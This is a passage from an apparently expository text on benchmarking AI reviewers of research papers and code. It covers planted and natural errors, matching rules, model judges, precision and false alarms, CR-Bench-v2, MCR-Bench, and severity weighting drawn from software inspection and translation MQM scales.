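Some planted errors aren't errors. When researchers read a sample from FLAWS, they accepted 53 of 59 errors planted by Gemini and 57 of 59 planted by GPT-5. The rejected ones only restated an assumption or pointed out a limitation the paper already had. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their own and judged 33 valid, 2 invalid and 5 ambiguous. Like harmless mutants, invalid errors count as misses when a critic rightly ignores them. If those 40 are typical, a perfect critic would score between 82.5% and 95%. Litvak only spot-checked the psychology errors, so the highest possible score on that test is unknown.

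A planted error can be valid and still differ from the errors that authors make. In the collusion paper, the altered formula sits beside results that the researchers obtained with the original one. Authors who had really used the weaker formula would have found in their experiment that collusion seldom works, and their paper would have been consistent. An edit to the text usually changes the method but not the results, so a critic may be able to notice that the two don't fit, a clue that many natural errors don't offer. The flaws in the stroke models don't have this weakness, because they change the predictions themselves.

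Another concern, raised by Nguyen and colleagues, is that language models wrote and checked the errors in their test and language models then looked for them. If all these models notice the same things, the test will contain too many errors that models find easily, and the detection rate will be too high. The filters in FLAWS have the opposite effect because they remove whatever a model noticed. Nobody can tell from the scores alone how much easier or harder the errors in either test are than natural ones.

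The mix of errors matters as much as their difficulty. A critic that finds 90% of statistical slips and 20% of design flaws would score 55% on a test with equal numbers of both. If four fifths of the errors in real papers were design flaws, it would find only 34% of all the errors in those papers (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 90%). Litvak spread the 100 errors evenly across the categories and says that the true mix is unknown.

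Litvak suggests estimating it from the detection rates. If critics catch 10% of the planted errors of some type, each natural error of that type they report would stand for ten. This applies Mills's formula to one category at a time, and it depends on the same assumption, that critics find planted and natural errors equally often. It also fails for a type that no critic catches, because there are no reports to multiply. Litvak's seven deletions suggest that such types exist.

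### Errors that authors have admitted

Researchers can also collect natural errors instead of planting flaws. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a test called SPOT from mistakes in published papers and preprints. They used papers that authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv, along with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published research.

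GPT-4o first selected 27,233 reports that pointed to a particular section, figure, equation or table. It then removed errors that a reader could find only with other documents or data. The researchers also dropped older papers, which the models might have seen in training, and 273 remained. Finally, they kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, and checked by hand that each was still visible in the paper. This left 91 errors in 83 papers. The authors had corrected 59 of the errors and retracted their papers over the other 32.

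Of the models available in spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 found 21.1% of the errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1%, and none of the other eight found more than 6%. One mathematics paper had a gap in the proofs of two central theorems, which invalidated most of the work. Both o3 and Gemini criticised only the one section that the gap didn't affect.

These scores are lower than those on planted errors, but they come from older models and mostly from other fields, so they don't prove that natural errors are harder. A fair comparison would give the same critic planted and natural errors of the same types, in similar papers, and apply the same matching rule to both.

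Admitted errors aren't a representative sample either. Someone had to notice each one, so the collection leaves out errors that everyone has missed, where a good critic would be most useful. It also leaves out errors that authors dispute or never respond to. And each error had to be in one identifiable place, so the collection is more likely to include a wrong equation than an argument that is weak throughout.

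Son and colleagues also removed some of the duplicated images, which were so common among the reports that they could have dominated the test. Of the 91 errors in the final collection, 37 are in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated or manipulated images, and 18 are mismatches between numbers in different parts of a paper. Only two concern the set-up of an experiment, which is where the tutoring study went wrong, so a critic that never noticed an unfair comparison could still find the other 89.

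## Scoring a review by its hits, vague comments and false alarms

After planting a flaw, a tester has to decide whether a review found it. Reviewers use their own words, and a comment can come close without saying what is wrong. Testers therefore need a matching rule for what a comment must contain to count as a hit.

### Strict and loose matching

Under a strict rule, a comment gets credit only if it names the altered part of the work, says how it is wrong, and explains why that matters. For the tutoring study, it must mention the extra teaching, point out that only the app group had it, and explain that it could have raised the scores. A comment that says only "This could be a confound" gets no credit.

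A looser rule might accept any mention of the extra teaching. The loosest might accept any doubt about whether the study supports its conclusion.

| | Strict rule | Any mention of the extra teaching | Any doubt about the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct review | hit | hit | hit |
| Buried review | miss | hit | hit |
| Generic review | miss | miss | hit |

In the buried review, the reviewer writes that the app group "also had extra teaching, which the authors could discuss", but doesn't explain why this matters. A tester who already knows the reason can easily fill it in and give the reviewer credit for it. The generic review gets its hit from the comment that schools need more research before they adopt the app, which could apply to any product in any school.

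Under the loosest rule, a critic can earn credit by hedging. If it ended every review with "Other factors may explain these results," that sentence would match any confounded comparison. About a fifth of the flaws that Ebadian and colleagues planted were confounded comparisons, so on a test with the same mix, the critic would get credit for about a fifth of the flaws without reading the work under review.

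The strict rule also has a drawback, because it gives a score of zero to the buried review, which would have sent a careful author back to the right paragraph. Ebadian and colleagues graded models' explanations as caught, partially identified or missed. This keeps the near misses visible, though someone still has to decide how much a partial answer is worth.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) contains a comment that would pass any of these rules. Claude Haiku was reviewing a function meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly calling itself with a new pair. Starting with 35 and 21, it showed that the next pair was 14 and 21, and that the pair after that was the same. The function would therefore never reach an answer, which anyone can check by hand.

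Testers can also set the scoring rule before they see any reviews. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) does this for 89 malicious pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other developers usually review before they add it. For each of the 89, a rubric lists the vulnerability, acceptable descriptions of how it works, the code a reviewer must cite as evidence, and other security complaints that earn no credit. A reviewer who rejects the change because of an imaginary weakness gets the verdict right but scores nothing for the diagnosis.

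### Can a model judge apply the rule?

People can apply a strict rule to a few dozen reviews, but large tests need an automatic method. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several in *From Static to Dynamic* while building MCR-Bench, a test of code review. Four senior developers decided which defects a sample of model-written comments had identified. The researchers then measured how closely each automatic method agreed with the developers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

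| Automatic method | Agreement with developers |
|---|---|
| Count the words shared with a reference comment | 0.21 to 0.27 |
| Ask a model judge to rate the comment's quality | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| Ask a model judge whether the comment identifies a given defect | 0.67 to 0.73 |

Shared words are a poor guide to whether two comments describe the same bug. Two people can describe one bug in different terms, and comments on different bugs in the same function may use mostly the same words. The three model judges did better, and each agreed more closely with the developers when it had a specific defect to look for.

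The evaluation of *ProReviewer* also gave GPT-5.4 nano a specific question. The model received a description of the planted error and why it was wrong, then rated its confidence that a review had identified the error. Only high-confidence hits counted. When the researchers compared 50 of the model's decisions with human ones, Cohen's kappa was 0.73, and 88% of the hits it reported were correct.

Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

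kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge and a person each report a hit in a quarter of cases, they would agree 62.5% of the time by chance (0.25² + 0.75²), so a kappa of 0.73 would mean that they agreed about 90% of the time. Correcting for chance matters because a judge that always answered "no" would be useless but would still agree with the person in 75% of cases, and its kappa would be 0.

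The judge sometimes recorded false hits because it applied a looser standard than its question required. For example, it could count a generic request to discuss generalisability as having identified that the experiments didn't support a claim about several domains.

ProReviewer found 27% of the planted errors, and the best competing system found 21%. If 12% of the reported hits are wrong, the 27% drops to about 24%, before adding any hits that the judge overlooked. ProReviewer would still lead if the judge wrongly credited both systems at the same rate. But a system that writes more generic comments gives the judge more chances to credit a hit wrongly, so its score is probably inflated more. A sample of 50 decisions is too small to check this.

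In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 104 papers from 2015 to 2025 and identified reliance on uncalibrated metrics as one of the field's critical gaps.

### Precision, F1 and long lists

Testers often combine the detection rate (the share of known flaws found) and precision (the share of comments that are correct) into a single score, F1:

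F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and detection rate. A critic with 80% precision and a 20% detection rate has an F1 of 32%, well below the ordinary average of 50%.

A critic can raise its detection rate by writing more. If each comment has a probability p of matching a planted flaw by luck, and the comments are independent, the probability that at least one of k comments matches is

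1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a loose matching rule gives each comment a 3% chance (p) of a lucky hit. Ten comments then have a 26% chance of at least one lucky hit, and fifty have a 78% chance. Fifty is realistic, since GPT-5.5 averaged 51 comments per paper in Litvak's test. If a strict rule lowers p to 0.1%, fifty comments have a 5% chance. The matching rule therefore provides most of the protection against long lists.

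*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) also lets each comment match only one planted error and counts each error only once per review. A vague remark therefore can't get credit for several errors, and repeating a good comment doesn't raise the score.

Precision should penalize padding, but whether it does depends on which comments count as correct. If every true comment counts, and a mention of the extra teaching is a hit, the buried review has a precision of 90% and an F1 of 95%. If only comments about the planted flaw count, its precision drops to 10% and its F1 to 18%. Neither F1 describes the review well, because the higher one gives a complaint about the title the same weight as the flaw that ruins the study, and the lower one treats that complaint as if it were false.

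### Clean copies, comment limits and ranking

The most direct way to count false alarms is to give the critic work without the flaw, such as the repaired version of the tutoring study.

Several code-review tests include clean items. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* has 50 harmless pull requests alongside the 89 malicious ones. *Sphinx* (2026) has 2,500 examples in five programming languages and includes 250 without bugs, partly to discourage overly negative reviewers. *Sphinx* compares a modified version of the code with the version the project merged, and turns the differences into a checklist. A model judge then decides whether the review covers each point on the checklist.

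The proportion of clean items has a large effect on precision. Imagine a critic that flags 80% of buggy programs and 10% of correct ones:

| In 100 programs | Buggy programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 buggy, 10 correct | 72 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 buggy, 90 correct | 8 | 9 | 47% |

The critic is equally good in both rows. On a test full of bugs, its flags would almost always be right, but in a project where most code works, more than half of them would be wrong. Testers should therefore report the false-alarm rate on clean items separately, and calculate precision for the mix of clean and buggy items that users will face.

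*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* makes this calculation for 100 programs, 10 of them buggy. Asking the reviewer to explain the problem and propose a fix, instead of giving only a verdict, led it to flag about two more correct programs. For the buggy programs it flagged, model judges decided that the explanation located the bug in nearly every case, and most of the fixes passed the tests. The explanations and fixes seem worth two extra false alarms, but on a project with very few bugs, the extra false alarms would soon outnumber the correct flags.

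False alarms have already done damage outside benchmarks. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, permanently stopped paying for reports of security flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. At that rate, the maintainers had to read more than twenty reports for each real flaw.

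Clean items are difficult to use because someone has to confirm that they are clean. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* checked the labels in existing code benchmarks against independent tests before using them. The problem is worse with research papers, since hardly any are free of flaws. The practical solution is to count only comments about the part that was altered. For the repaired tutoring study, a tester only needs to check whether the reviewer still objects to the teaching hours.

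Limiting the number of comments is easier, because it doesn't require a second version of the work. Xi and colleagues allowed each model ten passages, so no model could gain by listing fifty. The limit should be a maximum, because a critic that has to make exactly ten comments on a study with one flaw will have to fill nine of them with filler.

Ranking uses the critic's own order of importance. One common score is 1 divided by the position of the first hit, which gives the direct review 1 and the buried review 1/7, or about 0.14. Another is the detection rate at several cut-offs, which Xi and colleagues calculated for the first passage alone and for all ten. Either score is fair only if the critic knew to put the most serious problem first, since many human reviewers follow the order of the pages.

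Neither a limit nor a ranking shows what a critic does with sound work, so neither can replace a clean copy.

### Correct comments that match no planted flaw

A comment that matches no planted flaw may still be right, because the work can contain flaws the tester doesn't know about. Song's test used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Those 150 errors are unlikely to be the only ones, but the test counts a correct report of any other error as a false alarm. When the same model reviewed the work in a new session, its F1 was 28.6%. That low score reflects missed errors and real false alarms, along with an unknown number of correct comments that were counted as false alarms.

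The problem also affects comparisons. In an earlier experiment, Song found that a second round of review increased false positives by 62% without finding more of the planted errors. The extra false positives could be mostly nonsense, or they could be natural errors that the reviewer found after running out of planted ones it could see.

Testers could ignore unmatched comments, but then reviews wouldn't be penalized for padding. They could ask people to check these comments, but that is slow. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent, on average, about nine and a half minutes on each criticism.

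Running a program can settle whether a reported flaw is real. *Refute-or-Promote* describes more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, all agreeing that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular vulnerability. A single practical test showed that it didn't exist. Agreement among many models is weak evidence when they all find the same story plausible. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* ran the reviewers' proposed fixes for the same reason. Nobody can run a research paper, so tests of paper reviews still depend on someone's judgement.

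### CR-Bench-v2: real bugs traced to their source

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, avoided planting bugs. They began with SWE-Bench, a collection of 2,294 problem reports from open-source Python projects, each paired with the code change that fixed the problem. SWE-Bench measures whether a model can repair the code. Pereira and colleagues wanted to know whether a reviewer could have caught the bug before it got in, so they worked backwards:

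1. Claude Opus 4.5 read each report and its fix, and discarded cases that a careful review could not have prevented, such as requests for new features.
2. For every line that the fix changed, a standard tool called git blame identified the earlier change that had last touched it.
3. The researchers looked up the pull requests behind those earlier changes and kept the case only if there was exactly one.
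4. Claude wrote a short description of the bug for the judges to use.

This left 584 bugs. The experiments used 174 of them, from a part of SWE-Bench that people had checked by hand.

One of the bugs is in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Deleting a database index could cause a crash if the same columns also had a rule against duplicate values, because the code searched for one item and found two. A reviewer earns a hit on this pull request only by pointing to that search. GPT-5.2 instead warned of a "potential compatibility risk" if the project still supported very old versions of Python. The comment named a file and a line, predicted a specific error and proposed a fix. But the model didn't check whether the project still supported those versions, and the comment's human label was "noise".

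The tracing method can identify the wrong pull request, because git blame finds the last change to a line, and that change may have only reformatted it. According to GPT-5.2's comment, the Django pull request used a newer notation for sets and dictionaries throughout, so it may have rewritten the faulty line without creating the fault. Claude also looked at the fix but not the original pull request when judging whether a bug was preventable. Some of the 174 bugs may be impossible to find from the material the reviewers received, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

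The judges sorted every comment into three groups: hits on the known bug, valid suggestions about something else, and noise. The known-defect detection rate is the share of pull requests in which at least one comment hit the known bug. The usefulness rate is the share of comments that were hits or valid suggestions, so a correct report of a different bug also counts.

Pereira and colleagues tested four models, first with a single prompt and then with a second pass, in which the model reread its own review and looked for bugs it had missed. They also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google. These are averages over three model judges:

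| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Useful comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single prompt | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.2, second pass | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, single prompt | 23.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, second pass | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, second pass | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, second pass | 13.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

The best systems found about a third of the known bugs. Newer models may do better, since none of these was among the strongest by the time the results appeared in November 2026. A third is also a better result than it sounds, because all of these bugs had already got through whatever review the project gave them.

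Gemini Code Assist found only 14 of the 174 bugs, although the judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful. A team that tried it for a week and read its comments would probably be satisfied, because most of the comments would be useful and the missed bugs wouldn't appear in the review.

The second pass raised the detection rate of all four models, though for GPT-5.2 the gain was too small to rule out chance. The prompt told the model that it had probably missed important bugs and should keep any issue it was unsure about. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from listing more issues.

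The precision of GPT-5.2's second-pass reviews also depends heavily on how unmatched comments are counted. The reviews contained roughly 1,600 comments, about nine per pull request, and found about 57 known bugs. If one comment hit each of those bugs, fewer than 4% of the comments matched a known bug, but the judges called 89.8% of all the comments useful. The true precision could lie almost anywhere between those two figures.

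### How far the judges and experts disagreed

Pereira and colleagues had three models judge exactly the same comments, and for GPT-5.2 they also varied the judges' instructions. These are the results for its single-prompt reviews:

| Judge | Instructions | Known bugs found | Useful comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | standard | 26.4% | 81.7% |
| | strict | 25.9% | 38.2% |
| | lenient | 27.0% | 44.0% |
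| GPT-5.4 | standard | 31.0% | 99.1% |
| | strict | 24.7% | 94.3% |
| | lenient | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | standard | 29.3% | 77.8% |
| | strict | 21.8% | 41.1% |
| | lenient | 26.4% | 15.4% |

The share of known bugs found stays between 22% and 31%, but the share of useful comments ranges from 15% to 99%. The standard instructions explain some of the high values, because they told the judge to choose "noise" only for comments that were really annoying or unhelpful. It is harder to explain why two of the judges found fewer useful comments under the lenient instructions than under the strict ones.

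The three judges largely agreed on Gemini Code Assist's detection rate, putting it at 7.5%, 8.1% and 8.6%. They disagreed widely on its usefulness rate, which averaged 78.0% across scores of 58.1%, 77.7% and 98.1%. We can therefore be fairly confident that Gemini Code Assist missed most of the bugs, but much less confident that its comments were worth reading.

Human experts often disagreed on the same task. Two software engineers and a technical director labelled 60 comments as hits, valid suggestions or noise, and each pair agreed on between 48% and 75% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority of the experts on 71.7%, which is within the range of the experts' agreement with one another. When it differed from them, it most often downgraded a hit to a valid suggestion, so the detection rates based on its labels may be slightly too low. All 60 comments came from GPT-5.2, and the researchers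 didn't check the other two judges against people.

Pereira and colleagues recommend comparing systems only under the same judge. This works for rankings, since the second pass helped according to all three judges, but a team can't use the rankings to work out how many of the comments will waste its time.

### What human reviewers comment on

MCR-Bench takes its list of known defects from human reviewers. Zheng and colleagues collected 2,269 review tasks from pull requests that went through at least two rounds of comments and revisions. A language model extracted the defects that reviewers had raised, and developers checked the result. A comment from the model being tested counts as correct if it matches one of those defects.

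| Model | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.9% | 63.0% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.2% | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62.5% | 45.5% | 49.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.0% | 34.9% | 37.3% |

(The F1 scores are lower than the formula gives for the overall precision and detection rate, as happens when researchers calculate F1 for each task and then average.)

These detection rates are much higher than those in CR-Bench-v2, but the task is different. The models could read the earlier discussion between reviewers and authors, which may already name a defect that is still open, so they were partly tracking known problems instead of discovering new ones. Accordingly, the most common cause of false positives, at 32.5%, was reporting a defect that the author had already fixed.

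Another 27.8% came from what Zheng and colleagues call over-reviewing, in which a model presents a suggestion or a speculative worry as a defect. This category is the closest a code-review benchmark comes to measuring performative criticism directly. A further 22.4% came from models not knowing the conventions of the project or its field. The answer key contains only issues that human reviewers raised, so some apparent false positives could be real bugs that the reviewers missed. Zheng and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding pull requests that were later found to have introduced bugs.

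About 65% of the defects in MCR-Bench concern names, comments, layout, structure and missing tests rather than whether the program works. That proportion is normal for human code review. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine reviews at a software company and 371 from 23 reviews by students. They found that 75% of the defects did not affect what the software visibly did, and that fixing them made the code easier to understand and change. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found a similar ratio in more than 1,400 changes that followed reviews in two open-source projects.

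Human reviewers also raise false alarms. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an earlier study of 130 inspection sessions in which 22% of the findings were false positives, 18% were bugs that could cause a failure, and 60% concerned maintainability. If only those bugs counted as hits, the reviewers' precision would be 18%.

Not all maintainability comments are nitpicks. Mäntylä and Lassenius describe an experiment with two systems that did the same things, one of which had worse-structured code. Adding a feature to that system took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer. They also point out that such differences don't matter in a program nobody will ever change. Whether a comment on a confusing name is worth making therefore depends on how long people will work on the code, which neither a matching rule nor a precision score measures.

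## Weighting criticisms by severity

A detection rate gives a misspelt title and a ruined experiment the same importance, because each is one flaw. A critic can therefore score well by finding many small flaws and missing the only one that matters. Testers can correct for this by giving each flaw a weight for its severity, meaning how much harm it does to the work's purpose or conclusion. The severity-weighted detection rate is

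weighted detection = summed weights of the flaws found / summed weights of all known flaws

Suppose a paper has eight known flaws: one decisive, two major and five minor. Reviewer A finds the decisive flaw and one major flaw. Reviewer B finds one major flaw and all five minor ones.

| Weights (decisive, major, minor) | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (a plain count) | 2/8 = 25% | 6/8 = 75% |
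| 10, 5, 1 | 15/25 = 60% | 10/25 = 40% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 5/12 = 42% | 7/12 = 58% |

Each reviewer found one major flaw, so the comparison depends only on whether the decisive flaw outweighs five minor ones. It does if a decisive flaw counts 10 times as much as a minor one, but not if it counts 3 times as much.

The reviews are identical in all three rows, so a tester who chose the weights after reading them could choose the winner. The tester has to fix the weights and the severity of each flaw before the test, and justify the weights without relying on the results. Publishing a separate detection rate for each severity class also helps, because readers can then apply their own weights. Reviewer A's rates, for example, were 100% for decisive flaws, 50% for major ones and 0% for minor ones.

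### Major and minor errors in software

Software engineers were sorting errors by severity in the 1970s. Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a formal meeting at IBM in which about four programmers check a design or program for errors. For each error, a moderator records the type, whether something is missing, wrong or unnecessary, and whether it is major or minor.

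IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1978) defines a major error as one that would cause a malfunction or prevent the program from achieving its expected or specified results. In Fagan's sample list, copying the wrong part of a date into the year field is a major error, while a redundant check for a space and an introductory comment that needs more detail are minor.

The line between a minor error and no error was less clear. Fagan defines any error in almost the same words the manual uses for a major one. Under that definition, the redundant check wouldn't be an error.

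Fagan's measure of success, "error detection efficiency", is the percentage of all the errors in the product that the inspection found, regardless of severity. For one program at the insurer Aetna, inspection found 82% of the errors, which could include most of the major ones or leave many of them out.

IBM used severity to set a limit. For example, a company might reject code with more than one major problem per 25 lines. With such a limit, nobody has to decide how many minor errors are as bad as a major one. Reporting the detection rate for major errors alone, as Baxt and colleagues did for the emergency-medicine reviewers, also avoids that decision because it gives minor errors a weight of zero. By that measure, Reviewer A leads by 67% to 33% if the decisive flaw counts as major.

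### Penalty points in translation

Translation researchers use a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) to quantify differences in error severity. Translators mark each error in a translation and label its type and severity, and a formula then converts the labels into penalty points.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used MQM to compare machine and human translations of news. They defined three levels of severity:

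- A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a prominent place. It costs 5 points.
- A minor error wouldn't mislead the reader, but it would be noticeable or make the text less clear or appealing. It costs 1 point, or 0.1 if it concerns only punctuation.
- A neutral remark records a personal preference and costs nothing.

A passage too garbled for anyone to mark individual errors receives a 25-point penalty. In the English-to-German translations, punctuation accounted for 20% of the marked errors but less than 2% of the machine translations' penalty points. Punctuation would have ranked among the most important problems if every error had counted equally.

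The researchers fixed the minor weight at 1 and tried major weights from 1 to 10. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking of translation systems stable and telling the systems apart. That is a sound reason for choosing a weight, but it doesn't establish that a major error harms a reader five times as much as a minor one.

Many versions of MQM have a class above major, often called critical. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because its definition often depends on how people will use the translation. Other users kept it, with very different weights. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) gives the weights used by the translation company Unbabel, and *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to setting up an MQM evaluation, gives default weights. *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), from the European Union's Directorate-General for Translation,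 reserves its highest penalty for errors that make a text unfit for use.

These scales were designed to score translations, but the same weights can be used to score critics. If the decisive flaw belongs to the worst class on each scale, Reviewers A and B would score as follows:

| Scale | Minor | Major | Worst class | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues | 1 | 5 | no class above major | 50% | 50% |
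| Unbabel | 1 | 5 | 10 | 60% | 40% |
| *Preliminary Stage* | 1 | 5 | 25 | 75% | 25% |
| Directorate-General for Translation | 50 | 150 | 1,500 | 80% | 20% |
| Older MQM recommendation, cited by Freitag and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 100 | 88% | 12% |

Professional practice therefore favours Reviewer A, but the lead ranges from 0 to 76 points. A tester can't justify a set of weights just by saying that it comes from MQM.

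### A benchmark with three levels of severity

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested whether AI reviewers find severe errors more often than slight ones. They took 15 astrophysics papers posted online on one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning papers posted on one day in July. A language model then planted errors of four types at three levels of severity. These are some of the errors in the astrophysics papers:

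| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | a cited result of 14.3% becomes 16.5% | a paper based on observations becomes one based on simulations | a cited upper limit becomes a lower limit |
| Numbers | 0.34 becomes 0.35 in the abstract | −1.5 becomes −5.1 in the abstract | 14 galaxies become 140 in the abstract |
| Mathematics | a sum starts at 0 instead of 1 | a sum becomes a product | a formula adds a mass to quantities without units |
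| General issues | "affect" replaces "effect" | an expanding phase becomes a contracting one | the abstract contradicts the results |

Each paper had one unchanged copy and three copies with planted errors. Each altered copy normally contained four errors, one of each type, so that every combination of type and severity appeared once per paper. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total.

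The researchers tested twelve systems. Six paired a single model (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro) with either a short or a detailed prompt. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a journal referee's report, while the detailed prompt gave 5,946 words of instructions. Two more systems used the same prompts with Claude Code, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could also run programs and download papers. The other four were three publicly available reviewers and the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with software that checks equations and numbers.

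Three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided by majority whether a review had detected each error. They were unanimous in 93.5% of cases. If the panel was split or unsure, one judge reviewed the case again with the full paper, but this reversed only 2.7% of all decisions. The judges showed no sign of favouring reviewers built on models from their own company.

One researcher also checked 132 decisions on a single paper without seeing the panel's answers, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected. The detection rates may therefore be slightly too high, although one paper is too little evidence to say by how much.

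### The effects of models, prompts and tools

| Share of planted errors found | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

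In both fields, GPT-5.5's error detection rate was about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's when both models used the same short prompt. The detailed prompt roughly halved that gap. A test of one model with one prompt is therefore weak evidence about AI reviewers in general.

Skepthical found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public service tested only on astrophysics, found 40.7%. The other two public reviewers, small models trained for the task, found less than 3% in either field.

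Much of the detailed prompt's benefit came from telling the models what to look for. A 471-word prompt that only named the four types of error and gave brief examples produced most of the gain in detection. But in astrophysics, 17% to 27% of the single models' reports on unchanged papers were clearly false with the shorter prompt, compared with 3% to 6% with the detailed one. The additional instructions seem to have helped there mainly by preventing false alarms.

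Tools helped only when the prompt led the model to use them. With the short prompt, Claude Code read the astrophysics papers without writing any programs to check them, and it found fewer errors than the same model without tools. With the detailed prompt, it wrote and ran 21 programs. In astrophysics, its detection rate was then 12 percentage points higher for numerical errors and 16 points higher for mathematical errors than that of the model without tools. In machine learning, where the papers contained fewer equations, tools made no significant difference.

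Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did. Skepthical was required to download them, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with at most 26.7% for any other system. In machine learning, three systems that relied on the model's own knowledge did at least as well as Skepthical. The models' knowledge of the literature seemed better in that field, and a well-read person could spot more of its planted errors from memory.

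### False alarms on the unchanged papers

The false-alarm rate was the share of problems reported in the unchanged papers that were clearly false. In astrophysics, it was below 9% for every system except the two small models. In machine learning, it was below 10% for six of the remaining nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the three single models with the detailed prompt.

Reports of mathematical errors were the least reliable. Across the larger systems, 30% of these reports were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of reports about general issues. Reports of mathematical errors made up half of all false alarms.

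Skepthical's own mathematics software classified which of those reports were false. The 67% therefore depends partly on that software's reliability, and this could favour Skepthical, whose overall false-alarm rates were only 2.8% and 4.0%. For general issues, a panel of models did the classifying, and its members agreed with one another much less than the judges of planted errors did. No person checked either set of classifications.

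When false alarms are measured as a share of all reports, a reviewer can also lower its rate by adding true but trivial comments. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 12 clearly false reports with the short prompt and 9 with the detailed one, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 13.0% because its total number of reports fell from 131 to 69. Counting false alarms per paper would prevent this. Weighting them by severity would count a false report of a broken proof more heavily than a false report of a typo, which wastes less of an author's time.

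### Detection by severity

These are average detection rates for all the systems except the two small models:

| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, astrophysics | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Citations, machine learning | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numbers, astrophysics | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Numbers, machine learning | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Mathematics, astrophysics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% |
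| Mathematics, machine learning | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| General issues, astrophysics | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% |
| General issues, machine learning | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

The systems found blatant errors more often than subtle ones in all eight rows, though the upward trend across the three levels was statistically significant in only four. Skepthical still found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, as did GPT-5.5 and Claude Code when given the detailed prompt.

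A blatant error might distract a reviewer from a subtle one in the same paper, just as some of the *BMJ*'s reviewers may have stopped looking after finding a few fatal flaws. Zubeldia and colleagues found no measurable sign of this. The systems detected 50% of errors when the worst other error in the copy was clear and 45% when it was blatant, a difference that could be due to chance. Every altered copy contained several errors, so the experiment can't establish whether the presence of other errors affects detection at all.

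### An obvious error may do little damage

The general issues don't follow the pattern. In machine learning, the systems found 71.1% of the subtle general issues but only 45.2% of the clear ones. The subtle ones, which had the lower severity label, were mostly cosmetic errors such as typos, while the clear ones included contradictions between a paper's method and its results.

The labels mainly reflect how far an edit departs from what the paper should say, rather than how much damage it does. Writing 140 galaxies instead of 14 in an abstract is blatant, but the rest of the paper says 14 and lists all of them, so the conclusion still holds. Starting a sum at 0 instead of 1 counts as subtle. In the paper with that planted error, the formula divides by the square of the index, so the first term would be a division by zero and any calculation that used the formula as printed would fail.

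The tutoring study's flaw can be more or less obvious, but it ruins the conclusion either way. Most readers will notice the app group's extra teaching if the abstract mentions it, and few will if the only mention is in a footnote.

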